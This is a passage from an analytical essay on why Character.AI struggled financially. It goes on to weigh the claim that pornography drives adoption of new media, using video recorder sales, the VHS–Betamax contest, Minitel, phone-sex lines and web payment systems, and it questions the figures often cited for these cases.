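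The loss of young users is a weaker explanation than it seems, although they were probably a large part of the audience. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* (2024) estimated that monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million to more than 4 million during the summer of 2024, and took this as a sign that many users were children. Monthly users then fell from 20 million in early 2025 to the 12 million reported in the declaration. Yet revenue peaked in August 2026, nine months after the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Since the average user cost more in computing than they brought in, the company may have lost less money after eight million of them left. But it also lost any popular characters those teenagers would have made for other users.

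Lawsuits and regulators did more damage by scaring off investors. Many AI companies lose money but survive on outside funding. Character.AI's revenue had doubled in a year while its computing bill fell by about a third, and investors often back firms with figures like those. 杨 reports that none of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole company. That count should be treated with some caution, because 杨 also puts monthly running costs at $30 million, more than twice what the declaration implies. The departure of the founders and much of the staff would also have deterred investors.

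Most likely, weak economics made Character.AI dependent on investors, and legal trouble helped drive them away. But users' reluctance to pay was more a problem for Character.AI than for companion apps in general. Even at their August peak, its subscriptions brought in $8.4 million a quarter, about 6% of what Sensor Tower estimated for all companion apps earlier in the year. Other apps persuaded people to pay, sometimes for romance, which Character.AI offered for free, and sometimes for sexual content, which it banned.

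The sale may help show which of the two explanations is right. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually leave old claims with the seller, so the new owner should start without the existing lawsuits. If the app still loses money on its adult users, the lawsuits were not the main problem.

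## The claim that pornography drives new media

Character.AI gave romance away, banned pornography and never covered its costs, while some of its rivals charge for one or the other. The idea that sexual demand pays a new technology's early bills is much older than AI companions. Writers have applied it to printing, photography, video recorders, telephone lines and the web. It combines four premises:

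1. People who want pornography take up a new medium earlier than most.
2. They pay more for it.
3. Their spending is large enough to matter to the firms behind the medium.
4. Without them, the medium would have come later or in a different form.

The first three can be true while the fourth is false. Suppose a manufacturer must sell 100,000 machines in two years to keep its factory open, and 20,000 buyers want one for pornography. If 85,000 other people want one to record television, the 20,000 keep the factory open. If 150,000 others do, the factory stays open anyway, and the 20,000 only add to its profits. We therefore need to know how many other people wanted a machine, as well as how many bought one for pornography.

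### Johnson, Coopersmith and Barss

*Pornography Drives Technology* (Johnson, 1996), a law journal article written to oppose censorship, makes the broadest version of the claim. It credits pornographers with advancing media from vernacular speech and movable type to videotape, pay TV, 900 phone lines and the internet, and calls pornography "a positive good that encourages experimentation with new technology". *The Irresistible Rise of Porn* (Bakker and Taalas, 2007) found this history fairly complete but short of empirical data on most cases.

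Another weakness of the list is that it contains only media that caught on. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025) observes that every information technology since the printing press has spawned pornography. If so, the presence of pornography can't distinguish media that succeed from media that fail. According to Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, 3D pornography did not keep 3D technology from being a fad.

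Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, makes a more limited claim. *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (Coopersmith, 2000) argues that pornography stimulated interest in video recorders, camcorders, Minitel (a French online service) and the internet while they were still expensive, partly because they offered privacy. Pornography's role changed as prices fell. American Heritage, drawing on another of his articles, dates any real influence of pornography on technology to after the Second World War. Before that, pornographers used new media without influencing them much. Police in London caught a dealer with 130,000 obscene photographs in 1874, but photography did not depend on his trade. This view excludes about half of Johnson's list.

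The journalist Patchen Barss's position is harder to classify because his publishers claim more than he does in the best-known passage of his book, *The Erotic Engine*. One publisher suggests in its description of the book that cable television and the video recorder "might never have taken off without pornography". In the passage, which Digital Trends quotes, Barss argues that in 1979, when fewer than 1% of American households owned a recorder, customers for pornography paid enough for machines and tapes to keep a tiny market viable.

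### Did adult tapes keep the video recorder alive?

Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with the rival VHS format a year later. American Heritage reports that explicit tapes reached shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases, and made up more than half of recorded tapes sold over the next few years. Their share had fallen below 25% by the mid-1980s. Other writers have widely repeated the "more than half" figure, but the article doesn't give the count behind it.

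Hollywood soon followed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling home movies*, a distributor named Blay arranged for RCA and Zenith to give a film cassette to everyone who bought a recorder. By late 1978, competition had cut his market share to 50%.

Most people bought video recorders to record television. Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* gives wholesale figures for blank and recorded cassettes, and puts adult films at 14% of the recorded ones in 1983. Its figure for 1979, one half, is an assumption.

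| Cassettes sold to American dealers | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 10 million | 57 million |
| Recorded | 2.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Adult share of recorded cassettes | 50% (assumed) | 14% |
| Adult share of all cassettes | 10% | 2% |

These figures understate how much pornography people watched, because shops rented out most recorded tapes and one copy could serve dozens of customers. They understate the viewing of Hollywood films for the same reason. In 1983 dealers paid $2.15 billion for recorders but, if the 14% share also holds for dollars, only about $56 million for adult tapes.

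The adult industry's estimate of pornography's importance is far higher. Jeffrey Douglas, who ran its trade organisation, told the Los Angeles Times that 70% of people who bought recorders in the first three years gave adult films as a primary reason (*Adult Video Revenue Is Put at $4.2 Billion a Year*). That is hard to reconcile with a business history of the format war by Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992). *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* reports that three quarters of American owners in the late 1970s had bought no recorded tapes. If both figures are right, at least 45 of every 100 owners wanted the machine for adult films but never bought a recorded tape (70 + 75 − 100). Some of them rented or borrowed tapes, but 45 is a lot for that to explain. In 1983, when rental shops were spreading, 40% of owners still never used recorded tapes, and only 8% called them important.

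Production of the two formats nearly doubled each year between 1978 and 1981. At that rate, if customers for pornography made up a quarter of all buyers, losing them would have delayed any given level of sales by about five months (log₂ of 1/0.75, in years). If they made up 70%, the delay would have been about 21 months. These estimates assume that the early buyers did not speed up later growth, for example by paying for factories that then brought prices down. If they did, the delay would have been longer.

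But the delay could also have been close to zero. Cusumano and colleagues write that in the first years demand grew faster than producers could meet it. If one customer had not wanted a machine, another would have bought it, and the manufacturers would have lost little besides the chance to charge a higher price.

It is also very unlikely that the recorder would have failed altogether. Japanese factories made the machines for the whole world, and American buyers took only about a third of their output in 1979. By mid-1977 the ten largest consumer electronics companies were all marketing home recorders. Most of these firms had income from other products, and they knew that far more people owned televisions than recorders.

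Barss's argument works better for the video shops. The Los Angeles Times reported that an adult rental cost about a dollar more than the $2.76 average, which supports the premise that these customers pay more. Many small shops may have needed the extra dollar. In a trade survey covered by the Los Angeles Times (1987), the share of video shops carrying adult tapes fell from 82.9% in 1985 to 77% in 1986. USA Today presented the survey as evidence that adult tapes were the hottest product in small shops, while Billboard presented it as evidence of their decline. Both readings had some support, because the survey measured both how many shops carried the tapes and how well the tapes sold in those shops.

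### VHS and Betamax

The most famous version of the claim is that pornography decided the contest between VHS and Betamax. As people usually tell it, Sony kept adult films off Betamax, JVC did not object to them on VHS, and customers chose VHS to get the films.

Adult films were available on both VHS and Betamax. A speaker for the adult industry, quoted in Computerwoche's *Porn industry may be decider in Blu-ray, HD DVD battle*, boasted that it had put films on both. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, writes that Sony had no more control over what others recorded on its format than Kodak had over what people filmed. He suspects people began blaming adult films for Betamax's defeat because Sony refused to copy them for distributors. But independent copying firms were willing to do it.

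The dates don't fit the story either. Cusumano and colleagues give production and recording times for each year:

| Year | VHS share of the two formats' production | Longest Betamax recording | Longest VHS recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 39% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1977 | 44% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 1978 | 60% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1979 | 61% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

VHS took the lead over Betamax in 1978, when most VCR owners were not buying recorded tapes of any kind. Rented films strengthened its position in the 1980s, but Cusumano and colleagues think it would probably have won in the long run without them. Adult films were only part of the market for recorded tapes, so if that market did not decide the outcome, adult films did not either.

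Recording time mattered because people wanted to record television. RCA, one of the two leading American television brands, tested its own recorder with 200 customers in 1974 and concluded that a machine needed to record for at least two hours. In February 1977 it asked the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita, JVC's parent company, for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and within two months doubled VHS's recording time from two hours to four.

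Recording time alone doesn't fully explain the outcome, because Sony kept catching up. Sony did itself more lasting damage by refusing to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and it turned Hitachi away in 1975. JVC supplied Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and most of the big European brands, and invited its partners to help improve the format. By 1984 the VHS group had 40 members and the Betamax group had 12. Matsushita had also built enormous factories, and in 1978 the VHS companies could make about 126,000 machines a month, almost twice as many as their rivals.

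The evidence on price is mixed. Hall writes that competition among VHS manufacturers made their machines cheaper. Cusumano and colleagues found that basic models cost about the same and that neither side kept a price advantage for long. But in 1977 Zenith was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita, and RCA used low prices to win customers.

According to Digital Trends, Barss himself calls it a myth that pornography decided the contest between VHS and Betamax, and attributes Betamax's loss to its one-hour tapes. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago* puts more weight on licensing.

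Accounts of pornographers' preference for VHS over Betamax disagree about which format's running time suited adult films. Writers whom Bakker and Taalas summarise say adult producers favoured VHS because its tapes were longer. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* says pornographers chose VHS even though Betamax's short running time suited their films better, and praises them for having "unerringly picked winning media".

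### Blu-ray and HD DVD

Forecasters made the same prediction when two high-definition disc formats competed in the 2000s, but this time they disagreed about which one pornographers would help. Hall cites a television executive who told Macworld in 2006 that his company was backing Blu-ray because of the adult industry's supposed role in the earlier contest. According to Digital Trends, many people expected HD DVD to win because adult producers preferred it. Bakker and Taalas reported in 2007 that the big adult companies preferred Blu-ray.

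According to Hall, Sony's Blu-ray plants refuse to copy adult films, just as Sony refused in the Betamax years. Betamax lost its format war, and Blu-ray won the next one. Two cases prove little, but they give no reason to think that the policy determined either result.

### Minitel and paid telephone lines

France's Minitel gave users a small screen and a keyboard connected to an ordinary telephone line. The national telephone company had planned it as an information service, but users began messaging one another, and businesses soon followed with erotic chat services. In the early years these accounted for between a third and a half of all Minitel traffic, according to American Heritage. Bakker and Taalas report that the sex services soon employed 5,000 people and added considerably to the telephone company's revenue.

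As with roleplay tokens on OpenRouter, sexual chat probably made up a larger share of traffic than of users, because a chat lasts longer than looking up a telephone number. The sexual share then declined as people found other uses for the network.

On Minitel, demand for sex services was large enough to matter to the company, so the third premise holds. The fourth holds only in part. Bakker and Taalas describe both messaging and the sex services as unexpected, so the network existed before the demand for them. Without that demand, France would still have had Minitel, but with less funding and probably fewer chat services.

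Paid telephone lines support the claim better. In 1982 the US Federal Communications Commission ended the telephone company's monopoly on recorded messages, and businesses began selling sexual messages and, later, live sexual conversations. When local communities objected, the services moved to long-distance and then international numbers. By 1996 phone sex was a $2 billion business and accounted for an estimated 1.5% of all international calls.

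Many of the calls officially went to small, poor countries. A caller paid a very high rate to reach Niue, an island in the South Pacific. The island's telephone company forwarded the call, often to operators in Toronto, and shared the money with the sex business. Niue ended up with 10,000 telephone lines, four for every resident. The lawyer Frederick Lane, who wrote a history of the trade, argues that money from the calls helped small countries build the networks they needed to attract other businesses.

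Niue's network would very likely have been smaller without phone sex, since no other customer seems likely to have paid for four lines per resident. American Heritage also reports that Guyana earned as much as 40% of its gross domestic product from incoming calls, but that figure includes ordinary calls from relatives abroad, so the share from phone sex is unknown. The 1.5% made little difference to the world's telephone system but could transform an island's. The demand changed where companies put their lines and how they billed for calls, using technology that already existed.

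Pay television falls somewhere in between. Bakker and Taalas report that the French channel Canal+ gained many subscribers by showing weekly pornographic films, and that HBO used adult material in its marketing in 1979. The specialist British satellite channels had only 12,000 to 40,000 subscribers each.

### Inventors and early customers

Sellers of pornography seldom invented the media they used. The American firm Ampex built the first successful video recorder for television stations in 1956, and Japanese companies spent two decades making it small and cheap. Adult producers helped sell a machine that already existed by supplying tapes for it.

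Pornographers' best claims to invention concern the web. American Heritage reports that they were behind some of the systems for verifying online payments and invested in digital watermarks, hidden marks that help owners trace copied pictures. Playboy was prominent in this work. Virtual Dreams put half of its $700,000 monthly profit, or about $4.2 million a year, into interactive video.

The claim about payments is plausible because customers of adult sites often deny having made a purchase, which gave the sites an unusually strong financial motive to check who was using a card. But Digital Trends goes too far in writing that these sites adopted safer payment methods "years before Amazon or eBay came around". It dates the paid sites to the mid-1990s, and both Amazon and eBay opened in 1995. Other online shops also needed to take cards safely, so somebody would have built the systems before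 long, though adult sites may have improved the fraud checks sooner than other shops would have.

Claims about video are broader still. Penguin Random House Canada's page for Barss's *The Erotic Engine* says that without streaming software developed for pornography sites, CNN would be struggling to deliver news clips. But news channels had their own reasons to want online video, as did businesses that wanted to hold meetings remotely. Money from adult companies like Virtual Dreams could have brought better video forward by months or a few years. Showing a larger effect would require tracing a particular piece of software from an adult company to a mainstream one.

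Digital Trends makes a claim about demand for broadband rather than its invention. It argues that pornography gave people a reason to pay for fast connections around 2000, because Hollywood kept its films off the web for fear of piracy. This is the same argument made about the video recorder, and the same objection applies, since many people wanted faster connections for other reasons.

Demand for sexual content contributed more to the face-swapping programs that grew out of the 2017 deepfakes than to most of the media on Johnson's list.

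### Where the numbers came from

In July 1995, Time magazine put online pornography on its cover. It reported that 83.5% of the digitised images on Usenet, a collection of internet discussion groups, were pornographic. The figure came from a study by Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University.

*Census and Property*, an essay on the article, says that Time grossly distorted the figures, and cites an estimate that pornography made up only about half of 1% of all internet communications. That estimate and the 83.5% figure could both be right, because the 83.5% is a share of Usenet images only. Most of the internet at the time was text. Suppose Usenet carried a tenth of the internet's messages and one in 20 of those contained an image. If 83.5% of the images were pornographic, they would make up 0.4% of all messages (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.835). In this example, applying the 83.5% to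 the whole internet would overstate pornography's share by a factor of about 200.

Another problem was that Rimm inferred people's tastes from a list of the most downloaded files on a popular adult bulletin board, a private service that people dialled into with a modem. People who dial an adult service will mostly download adult pictures, so the list is weak evidence of everyone else's tastes. Time's *Online Erotica* did quote the sociologist Edward Laumann, whose national survey had found Americans' sex lives far more ordinary than such downloads suggested, but the percentage spread more widely than the doubt. Applying counts of images on Civitai to AI images in general would be the same mistake.

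Revenue estimates have been just as imprecise. Berkman Klein Center's *Pervasive, Popular, Profitable, and Private* repeats a 2000 estimate that pornography was a $10 billion industry in the United States, and a New York Times Magazine remark a year later that this was on the low side. It also says that pornography "arguably sustains the Internet". The estimates of online revenue that Bakker and Taalas collected don't come close to supporting that claim. One put the American market in 2000 at between $175 million and $1 billion. Lane attributed $1 billion to $2 billion of the $10 billion to websites. Bakker and Taalas had already warned that the figures for earlier decades seemed to rest on uncertain and perhaps dubious sources, though they did not doubt that the revenues were huge.

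People on every side had a use for large figures about pornography. Time predicted that conservatives would find plenty in Rimm's report to support their arguments. Johnson, writing against internet censorship the next year, wanted to credit pornography with progress, so he needed it to be important. The adult industry's trade group wanted respect for its part in building the video business. None of them had much reason to check whether a striking figure was too high, and few outsiders were measuring. Digital Trends mocks this by opening its article with the claim that pornography makes up 99% of the internet, then admitting that the writer made it up.

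### When other customers arrive

Coopersmith's account explains why pornography can look important at first and minor later. Adult customers tolerate high prices and clumsy machines in return for privacy. Once the price falls, people with other interests arrive in much greater numbers. Adult tapes fell from perhaps half of recorded cassettes to 14% of wholesale volume while the number of tapes grew. Roleplay's share of OpenRouter's tokens has probably fallen similarly since 2025, as coding agents multiplied.

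Adult customers also stop paying extra when they can get the same thing for less. *Net hurts porn industry* (Collier, 2007) summarises a New York Times report that American sales and rentals of adult videos had fallen from $4.28 billion to $3.62 billion, about 15%, as free and cheap material spread online. The second premise therefore depends on scarcity. It was true of customers in 1979 who had no other private way to watch an explicit film, but less true of customers in 2007 who had a fast internet connection.

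Sexual demand can also slow a medium down. Cable companies' pay-per-view services relied heavily on pornography in the 1990s, and Digital Trends argues that this gave mainstream studios a reason to look elsewhere. Video on demand took off only when iTunes and Netflix offered a large choice of ordinary films and no pornography. This is one writer's judgement, and better internet connections surely helped too. But investors who questioned OpenAI's plan for erotica and payment companies that dropped Civitai showed a similar fear of being associated with sexual content.

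American Heritage asked Coopersmith whether sex would continue to shape technologies. "Absolutely," he replied, adding that its role might often be hidden. He reasoned that people develop technology to get what they want, and that sex is one of the first things they use it for. By the same reasoning, everything else people want, including recordings of football games, would shape technology too.
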